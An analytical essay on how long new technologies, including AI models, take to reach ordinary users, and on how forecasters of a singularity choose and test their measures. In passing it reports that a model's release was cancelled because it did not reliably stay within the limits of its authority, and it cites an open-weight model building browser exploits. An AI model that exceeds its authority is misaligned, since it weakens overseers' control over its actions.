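Across all 31 technologies, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. In rich countries, which were already early adopters, it halves about once a century.

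The decline in lags over two centuries is too large to be an accident, but the most recent figures exaggerate it. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and the researchers required more than ten years of observations, so a country that first used the internet in the late 1990s couldn't appear in their sample. Similarly, nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for a technology from 2009. Fink and colleagues find that lags shrink five or six times as fast for inventions after 1990, but this result comes from three generations of mobile networks, for which the data count people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

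The starting date is also debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads in the 1890s. Counting from then would add about 80 years to the lag.

Forecasters also can't just extend the trend toward shorter adoption lags. If the internet took six years to reach the average country and lags kept falling by 4.3 years per decade, the predicted lag would be negative for anything invented after about 1997, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend can't continue forever.

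These studies estimate when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most of its people do. Countries have come to adopt new technologies sooner, but how intensively they use them has improved much less. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies, after adopting a technology, use it about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was slightly wider for newer ones. The gap narrows as a technology ages, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

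### Why factories were slow to use electric motors

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, although factory owners had been able to buy them since the 1880s. David estimates that motors reached the halfway point about two decades later, as did electric light in homes.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, owners at first kept this system and replaced only the steam engine with electric power. The larger change was to give each machine its own motor, which factories began to do in the 1920s. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off the ones they weren't using. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole shift to between 1880 and 1930.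 He considers the energy savings less important than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that manufacturing productivity accelerated only after the First World War.

David argues that the delay occurred because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. If factories last 30 years and every new one is electric, half will still run on steam after 15 years, even though everyone who builds a factory prefers electricity. The price of a motor is therefore a poor guide to when motors became common, because factory owners also had to pay for a new building.

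### Models that exist before the public can use them

Outsiders rarely know when an AI model first worked, because the company decides when to announce it. Once it worked, o3 therefore took at least the four months between its announcement and its release to reach users.

Companies held back several systems in 2026. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated May, as unreleased. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. In October, outsiders could read mathematics written by a model they couldn't use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but initially restricted access, according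 to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

A single model can also have several access dates. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but planned to let only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under that plan, a customer outside the group could have access to frontier technology for writing a report that month, but not for testing a network's defences.

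There is no sign that ordinary users are getting access to new technologies sooner after they are developed, and the wait may be getting longer for the most dangerous abilities. The evidence is a handful of cases that companies chose to disclose or journalists uncovered, which isn't enough to calculate an average.

### How far open-weight models trail

A company that sells access to a model can withdraw that access or refuse certain requests. It has much less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The release date of an equally capable open-weight model is therefore a date by which the original developer can no longer restrict a capability.

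Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

The wait for a particular capability can be longer than that. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, narrowly outscored o3 when it came out on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. Epoch's method gives a shorter lag because it counts from the last date on which the frontier was no better than the open model. Closed models improved little on o3 until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even on the stricter test Kimi K2.5 was only about six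 months behind.

Some of the capability scores probably overstate how good open-weight models are. Epoch says these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into seven or eight months. It also warns that the outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large. The index also leaves out closed models that companies never release, so open models could be even further behind the best existing system.

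The estimates disagree about the trend. Epoch's previous average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag has grown slightly on its index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds a lag of four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten in earlier internal tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026, and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Releases are irregular and can move these averages by a month or two, so there is no clear evidence that the lag is shrinking or growing.

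These lags are short, which limits how long restrictions on closed models remain effective. In tests that Epoch published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Most ordinary users can't run the largest open-weight models on their computers, but they don't have to wait much longer for a model they can run. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

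### What a fixed capability costs

Companies usually price AI by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A buyer cares about the price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only by half.

Three recent estimates of how fast prices fall imply very different waits. The last column shows how long a price would take to fall a hundredfold, for example from $3,000 to $30. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

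| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing a task | 13-fold, or 92% | Less than 2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold, or 80–90% | 2 to 3 years |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | 40% | 9 years |

The thirteenfold figure from Epoch AI covers the period since 2023. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the models with the best combination of price and score from April 2024 to November 2025. They found slower price declines than some earlier studies of token prices, partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

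*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. Its main estimate is that the price of a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent. The prices of existing models hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall came in steps, when new models went on sale that offered more capability for a similar price. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

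Much of the disagreement comes from which prices the researchers follow. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including expensive ones with few customers, while the other two estimates track what buyers pay if they always switch to the best deal. When Zhu gave more weight to the most used models, among 56 with records of use in 2025, he found that prices fell by about 95 percent a year. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that active buyers have seen much larger price cuts than his main index shows.

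Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a finished task has fallen, but they are too limited to refute Epoch's estimate. He had token counts from only one point in 2026 and applied them to earlier months, and his series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rises between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models are larger and use more tokens. When they held the cost constant, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions improved about half as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that progress on long tasks is just as fast when spending is capped at a fixed fraction of the cost of paying a person to do them. Both could be right, since Gundlach and colleagues also found that rising costs explained much less of the progress in mathematics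 and software.

Prices have fallen fast, but the wait until ordinary users can afford a new technology gets shorter only if prices fall faster than before. Neither Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* nor Zhu's index shows the decline speeding up. The first already described falls of tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025, and the second was flat in 2026.

### Weekly users and firms

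OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. In contrast, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

ChatGPT's 900 million users are about 11 percent of the world's population, half the share of American firms that use AI. The two figures also measure different kinds of use. The ChatGPT figure includes people who ask for a recipe once a week, while the survey of firms may miss employees who use personal accounts at work, because their managers don't know about it.

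The Census figure also gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 100,000. Suppose that 90 firms have five workers each and ten firms have 500 each, and that 15 percent of the small firms and 60 percent of the large ones use AI. Just under 20 percent of all the firms use AI, but those firms employ 56 percent of the workers.

If the share of firms using AI kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half in 2031. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches half around the end of 2029. Either date would be seven or eight years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a much shorter time than the electric motor took. The comparison isn't quite fair, because David measured the share of factory power that came from motors, while a firm can count as an AI user after very little use. On the evidence so far, firms are starting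 to use AI sooner than they started to use earlier technologies, but whether they will use it deeply any sooner is much less certain.

Measuring depth by activity can be misleading, as software shows. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products, and some may have waited for people to test it or decide whether it was worth releasing. Downloads didn't rise to match, so users saw even less of the increase than programmers did.

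## Tracking the best technology or the technology most people have

AI has changed programmers' daily work far more than it has changed the software everyone else uses, so a forecaster who watches programmers would describe 2026 very differently from one who watches users. Forecasters of a singularity face the same choice. Some track the best existing technology because a singularity might begin there. Others track what most people have or use because they think a singularity has to change people's lives.

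### The argument for the frontier

The argument has four steps:

1. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems.
2. The systems that do this are the ones their makers hold, and the makers can put them to work as soon as they run.
3. Nobody outside the laboratory needs access for the process to start or continue.
4. The process could therefore be far along, or over, before the public can use any of the systems involved. Public access comes too late to serve as a signal.

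AI laboratories seem to be unusually quick adopters. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that they face little regulation, are very good at using AI, and have no particular obstacle to using their latest models. The group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considers laboratories, governments and armed forces the most important adopters.

The claim that nobody else needs access is weaker. A laboratory has to pay for chips and electricity, and some of that money comes from customers. Investors can provide it instead for some years, but probably not indefinitely. Users also supply information. The AI Futures Project itself suggests that a future AI could learn about society from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT each day, which a laboratory without users wouldn't have.

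Whether public access comes too late depends on how long the singularity takes to arrive. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky predicted that it would follow between one hour and one year after someone built a machine with transhuman scientific ability. If it takes an hour, the public could not get access first. If it takes a year and the makers release the machine after four months, the public has eight months' notice. A four-month delay makes little difference if it takes eight years.

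### The argument for use

The opposing argument starts from Ulam's description of the singularity as a point after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Human affairs change when people, firms and governments do things differently. A machine that nobody uses changes nothing, however capable it is, so forecasters should measure use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view of this kind. They set it out in an essay called *AI as Normal Technology* and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that a long chain of causes separates the two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages:

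- methods, such as a large language model;
- products, such as a code editor built on the model;
- early adoption, such as individuals using the editor to make simple apps;
- adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only some of the stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether they agreed with this view.

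Their evidence comes largely from institutions where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

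They don't think self-improvement would remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. A program can learn chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because their developers couldn't safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads. Learning about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies won't allow those as fast as a computer could propose them.

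The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the most cautious adopters, while the boldest determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Hours of use can also understate influence, since a government adviser could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data.

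The driving example is good evidence against treating two decades as a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that clinical trials can go faster. The study of doctors shows that people can adopt AI quickly without their employers, though not how much patients' treatment changed.

The group also expects a superintelligent AI to help its owners get past slow institutions, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a solvent for human institutions. In another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

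The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because even an intelligence explosion would depend on laboratories using their own models for research. They disagree about how widely AI must be used: the AI Futures Project thinks a few organisations could be enough, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects that matter require changes throughout society. Narayanan and Kapoor are still planning an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross certain capability thresholds. They regard crossing these thresholds as necessary, but not always sufficient, for large effects.

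Their view doesn't give a date. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045.

### Social shear

Finney anticipated part of this dispute on 7 September 1998, when he suggested that ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could incorporate them, because people are conservative and already own a lot of older technology. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together. He called the resulting strain "social shear". Economic growth would then be the wrong measure of progress, since it would reflect only what society had absorbed.

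Hanson replied that people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the speed at which they absorb change has long limited growth. If he is right, output already reflects slow absorption, and there is no reason to abandon it as a measure.

Michael Lorrey, another participant, proposed measuring the gap in software generations instead of years. He expected people who fell more than a certain number of generations behind to become obsolete in their careers and culture. This unit helps distinguish Finney's position from Hanson's, because a constant delay in years can stay constant in generations or grow without limit, depending on how the frontier grows.

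### What a fixed lag does to the gap

Suppose that ordinary users always have what the frontier had L years earlier. If the frontier grows exponentially with a doubling time of d years, it is ahead of them by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A doubling time of four months and a lag of two years put users six doublings behind, which is a factor of 64.

| Doubling time of the frontier | Four-month lag | Two-year lag | Ten-year lag |
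|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 64 | About 1 billion |
| 19 months (computing per dollar) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 23 years (output growing by 3% a year) | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.3 |

These factors stay the same for as long as the lag and the doubling time do. Users who are six generations behind today will still be six behind in ten years, which is the kind of steady gap Hanson described. Their technology also grows at the same percentage rate as the frontier. A forecaster could track either one, find the same doubling time, and then add or subtract two years. (A factor of 64 in computing power doesn't make a system 64 times as useful, so the size of the gap means little without knowing what the units are worth.)

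On a hyperbola with its pole at T, the frontier is ahead by a factor of

1 + L/(T − t)

and this factor rises as the pole gets closer. The table assumes a lag of two years.

| Time before the pole | Frontier ahead by a factor of | Growth per year at the frontier | Growth per year for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 year | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 month | 25 | 1,200% | 48% |

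These figures illustrate Finney's social shear. Ten years before the pole, the lag is barely noticeable. In the last month, users are between four and five doublings behind, though still only two years behind on the calendar. On the day the frontier's curve becomes infinite, users' technology is growing by 50 percent a year, and the usual formula puts the pole of their curve two years away.

Tracking what users have therefore gives less warning, but a forecaster can still work out when the frontier reached a given level if the lag is known and constant. A changing lag is a bigger problem because it distorts the measured rate of progress. Suppose the frontier doubles every year and users go from four years behind to two over a period of four years. Users see six doublings in that time while the frontier goes through four, so a forecaster who tracks users will estimate a doubling time of eight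 months and wrongly report that the frontier is accelerating. If companies instead begin to withhold their models, and the lag grows from nothing to one year over two years, users see one doubling instead of two, and progress seems to have slowed by half.

### Which account fits 2026

Events in 2026 give some support to the argument for tracking the frontier. Several companies had AI systems that the public couldn't use, including the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematics papers. A private system can therefore produce work that affects people who can't use it. But these cases don't show that private systems have made AI research accelerate from one round to the next, which the argument requires.

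The economic figures show only limited signs of a transformation, which supports the argument for tracking the technology most people have. But about a quarter of the researchers in the small October survey said that self-improving AI already existed. If they are right, it can exist for some time without much effect on the economy.

Finney and Hanson could both cite as support the study of programmers, in which AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. The later stages of the work didn't keep pace with the first. The mathematics papers may create a similar backlog, since mathematicians have to read them before anyone can build on them with confidence. Finney would expect such backlogs to keep growing, while Hanson would expect them to resemble the queues of unused ideas that have always existed.

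Hanson's account fits the year slightly better, because nobody has found a clear increase in the relevant lags, such as the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. But this is weak evidence against Finney, because on a hyperbola with a two-year lag, the ratio of the frontier to the lagging technology rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 between ten and five years before the pole. No current measure of AI is precise enough to detect that change.

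### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's record shows how much depends on whether a technology has to exist or be common. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two, 17 partially correct and three wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reported an earlier count of his, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions from the same book entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

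Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. A companion post with the same title explains the design. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forums Less Wrong and Reddit. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated statements from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". They made 531 ratings in all, ranging from ten to the full 172 per person.

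Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a statement that came true by 2011 counted. He told the volunteers to decide for themselves what words such as "most" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated nearly all the same statements but could choose which ones to work on.

For the later predictions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked volunteers to rate 105 statements on the same scale, and 34 returned ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

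| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

(The table leaves out Kurzweil's "partially correct" and the volunteers' "cannot decide".)

Small delays can't explain the difference between 86 and 42 percent. Kurzweil gained only 12 predictions by counting those that came true a year or two late as correct, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two years' leeway. Some of the difference comes from how each scorer divided the book into predictions. Some may come from volunteers not having heard of a new product, or from Kurzweil grading his own predictions generously.

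Much of the rest depends on what ordinary words mean. One reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil called a thing "common" if anyone sold it, at any price and in any quantity. The reader would use the word only for things that people wouldn't be surprised to see. The table applies both standards to five predictions for 2009, using the facts Kurzweil gives in his own defence.

| Prediction for 2009 | If the technology had to exist | If it had to be common |
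|---|---|---|
| Displays that project images onto the eye | True, since some US Army units used them | False |
| Telephones that translate speech | True, since apps went on sale in 2009 | Doubtful, since they had been on sale for only a few months |
| Three-dimensional chips | True | True for image sensors, false for chips as a whole |
| Computers in clothing and jewellery | True | Depends on whether a phone in a pocket counts |
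| A supercomputer that performs 20 quadrillion operations a second | False, since IBM planned to start one in 2012 | Not relevant |

Kurzweil defends his prediction about eye displays by pointing out, fairly, that he said only that they would exist, not that they would be common. But he had written that translating telephones and three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he defends those predictions with similar evidence. He had demonstrated a prototype of a translating telephone in 2008, and apps became popular in late 2009, so the technology went from prototype to sale just before the deadline. For the chips, he cites a forecast that one stacked type would make up 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

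If a technology takes ten years to go from existing to being common, a forecaster who can choose either standard afterwards gains ten years of room for error. Stating the standard in advance removes that room. Some of the predictions for 2019 failed by both standards, however. Kurzweil expected a virtual environment of touch to be "widely available and fully convincing" by then, but no laboratory had a fully convincing one.

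The two standards can give very different dates. IBM expected the supercomputer to be running at a national laboratory in 2012. At 20 quadrillion operations a second, it would have twice the power that Kurzweil thought necessary to imitate the functions of a human brain. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 19 months, an ordinary buyer will be able to get one brain's worth for $1,000 in about 2033, some 21 years after the laboratory. Which date matters depends on whether Kurzweil expects progress to come from one well-funded team or from the computers that everyone owns.

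### Whose technology to track

The forecaster should track the technology held by whoever drives the feedback that the claim describes. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or a small group rapidly gains capability, from a global one, in which the whole economy changes. The best existing technology is usually the right standard for a local singularity, and technology in widespread use is usually right for a global one.

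In another post from 1998, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones. He saw no reason why this feedback loop should make progress explosive instead of exponential. The loop fits neither case neatly, because the people driving it are chip designers, who form a large industry but a tiny part of the population.

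| Claimed feedback | Who drives it | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems design better AI systems | A few laboratories | The best system they run, released or not |
| Chips help engineers to design faster chips | Chip designers | The computers that design teams use |
| Machines replace workers, and the extra output pays for more machines | Firms throughout the economy | Machines and software in use |
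| Better communication spreads solutions, which improve communication further (Heylighen) | Almost everyone | The networks and tools that most people use |

The rule is harder to apply when the drivers depend on other people. If a laboratory's research would stop within a year of losing its customers, those customers are part of the loop, and the forecaster has to track sales as well as capability. The same applies to the factories that make its chips.

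Outsiders may be unable to test the system that matters because its developer keeps it secret. A forecaster can start from the best released model and allow for the delay before release. If capability doubles every four months, a laboratory that withholds its models for four months is ahead of the public by a factor of two, and one that withholds them for a year is ahead by a factor of eight. The forecast should show estimates for both delays, since outsiders rarely know which is more accurate.

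An intelligence explosion might start in one laboratory, but once an equally capable open-weight model appears, anyone with enough computing power could continue it. A forecast may also describe two stages, with AI first speeding up research inside laboratories and then transforming the economy. It then needs two dates, one based on the laboratories' systems and a later one based on widely used technology. If the forecaster gives only the first, readers may mistake it for the date when their own lives will change.

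A sudden singularity could start with many people rather than a few. In September 1998, Vinge thought the most likely scenario was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence emerges from large numbers of networked processes. If the loop runs through devices that people already own, the forecaster should track those devices, even though the change would be as abrupt as one that started in a laboratory.

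Some claims involve no feedback, so there is no driver to identify. If the claim is only that a superhuman machine will exist, a single machine in a laboratory would make it true, and the forecaster should track the most advanced technology. If the claim is that ordinary life will change, the forecaster should track what ordinary people have and do. Sullivan imagined a case that most economic measures of either kind would fail to detect. People might merge into a shared pool of minds that no science-fiction writer could describe, while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

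## Testing whether a series supports a date

A forecaster's series probably rises, and it may rise faster than it used to, but that isn't enough to give a date. Some curves accelerate forever without becoming infinite, and over a short record they can look almost the same as curves that have a pole, a point in time at which they become infinite.

### When accelerating growth has a pole

In August 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the exact condition for a pole in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A be the measure, and f(A) the amount it rises per year when it stands at A. Each further unit then takes 1/f(A) years. Adding up these times from today's level, A₀, to infinity gives

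time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

There is a pole if this total is finite, provided that f(A) stays above zero all the way up.

A hyperbola that stands at 100 today and 200 in ten years has f(A) = A²/2,000, and the integral comes to 2,000/100, or 20 years. An exponential through the same two points has f(A) = 0.0693A. Its integral is a logarithm, which has no upper limit, so there is no pole. Adding up the doubling times gives the same results. On the hyperbola they are 10 years, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20, while on the exponential each one is 10 years, so the total has no limit.

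The function f(A) = kA log A, where k is a constant, lies between these two. The growth rate of A is k log A, which rises without limit, so each doubling takes less time than the last. But the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that series adds up to infinity. Growth is therefore faster than exponential but has no pole.

The table compares such a curve with a hyperbola. Both start at 2 and grow at a rate of 4.8 percent a year.

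| Year | A log A: level | A log A: growth rate | Hyperbola: level | Hyperbola: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.8% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 2.6 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 4 | 9.6% | 3.8 | 9.2% |
| 20 | 16 | 19% | 51 | 123% |
| 30 | 256 | 38% | no meaning | no meaning |
| 50 | 4.3 billion | 154% | no meaning | no meaning |

The levels of the two curves differ by at most 4 percent for ten years. The hyperbola then becomes infinite just before year 21, while the other curve stays finite.

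Ord thinks A log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from. A log A has no pole, but according to Sandberg, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to produce one. Nobody can measure progress in AI research precisely enough to distinguish A log A from A(log A)².

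Rising growth rates don't imply a date for a singularity. In one of Ord's examples, a measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure will be growing by 240 percent a month after two years, but it will still be finite.

One quick check is to plot one divided by the growth rate. If f(A) is A raised to a power greater than 1, as it is for the hyperbola, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the pole. In Ord's example, its values are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, so the curve flattens out above zero. A forecaster with data from only the first two months would have drawn a line through 10 and 5 and predicted infinity in month three.

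Even a long straight line wouldn't prove that a pole is coming, because the integral covers every level up to infinity and the data cover only the levels reached so far. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f(A). A forecaster who predicts a pole therefore needs a reason to expect the same law to hold beyond the observed levels.

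### How long each round takes

The integral also assumes that improvement is continuous, but AI research proceeds in rounds, because a system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Suppose A starts at 1 and f(A) = A². If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If there is instead one round a year, and each adds A² to the level, A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years, but remains finite at every date.

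When progress comes in rounds, reaching infinity in a finite time takes infinitely many rounds. Ord shows that progress does so if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any limit. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, adding a single point each time produces a pole after two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so no amount of improvement per round will produce one.

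This makes a falling doubling time weaker evidence of a pole than it seems. Suppose a laboratory completes one round a year and each round squares the measure, which goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. The first round contains one doubling, the second two and the third four, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to six and then three. It keeps falling towards zero, but there is no pole because every round still takes a year.

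A forecaster who predicts a pole should therefore track the length of a round as well as the level of the measure. Within AI research, Ord puts a round at seconds for improving the software around a model, months for improving the main stage of training, and decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. He doubts that anyone can shorten all of these rounds towards zero, and suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report how long their training rounds take.

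He finds it plausible that, if the rounds have a minimum length, growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. A hyperbola might fit the first phase closely and have its pole at a date when nothing special happens.

### What a change of scale does

Forecasters often plot a logarithm or a percentage instead of the original quantity. Ord finds that this can easily change whether growth looks faster than exponential. It doesn't change whether there is a pole, as long as each version of the measure grows without limit whenever the other does. The table shows the effect on an exponential and a hyperbola that both rise from 100 to 200 in ten years, using base-10 logarithms.

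| Year | Exponential | Its logarithm | Hyperbola | Its logarithm | Hyperbola as a score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.00 | 37 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.30 | 200 | 2.30 | 61 |
| 15 | 283 | 2.45 | 400 | 2.60 | 78 |
| 19 | 373 | 2.57 | 2,000 | 3.30 | 95 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.60 | infinite | infinite | 100 |

The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and neither curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Chess ratings are similarly a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning.

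The logarithm of the hyperbola becomes infinite on the same day as the hyperbola, but its values show very little sign of this beforehand. One day before the pole, the hyperbola is at 730,000 and its logarithm is only 5.9. Estimating the time left by dividing one by the growth rate also fails on the logarithm. In year 0 the logarithm is growing by about 1.1 percent a year, which would put the pole 92 years away instead of 20. In year 19 the same calculation gives between seven and eight years, when only one is left.

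The last column works differently because a score can't exceed 100. Suppose the hyperbola is the average number of hours a machine works between errors, errors occur at random, and the score is the percentage of 100-hour jobs the machine finishes without an error. The score grows by a steady 5 percent a year and reaches 100 in year 20, when the average time between errors becomes infinite. Both results mean that the machine has stopped making errors.

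Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where early equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, is somewhat like the hours between errors. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's set. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and it wouldn't necessarily finish a round of AI research any faster, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the system's speed.

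### Pedersen's Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published in February 2026, is a half-joking attempt to date the singularity, with a countdown to the millisecond. Its method is more careful than its tone suggests, but it makes mistakes that are common in serious forecasts.

Pedersen used five series:

- scores on MMLU, a test for language models;
- the number of tokens that a dollar buys;
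- the gap between releases of leading models;
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months;
- the share of code written by AI, from figures for the coding assistant Copilot.

He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the curve

y = k/(T − t) + c

where T is the pole. Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared one T. The best value of T always turned out to be the latest date he had let the computer try. A hyperbola with its pole 1,000 years away is almost a straight line, since its slope rises by only 1 percent in five years, and a straight line suited the combined data better than any visible bend. If he had ended the search in 2100, he would have got 2100.

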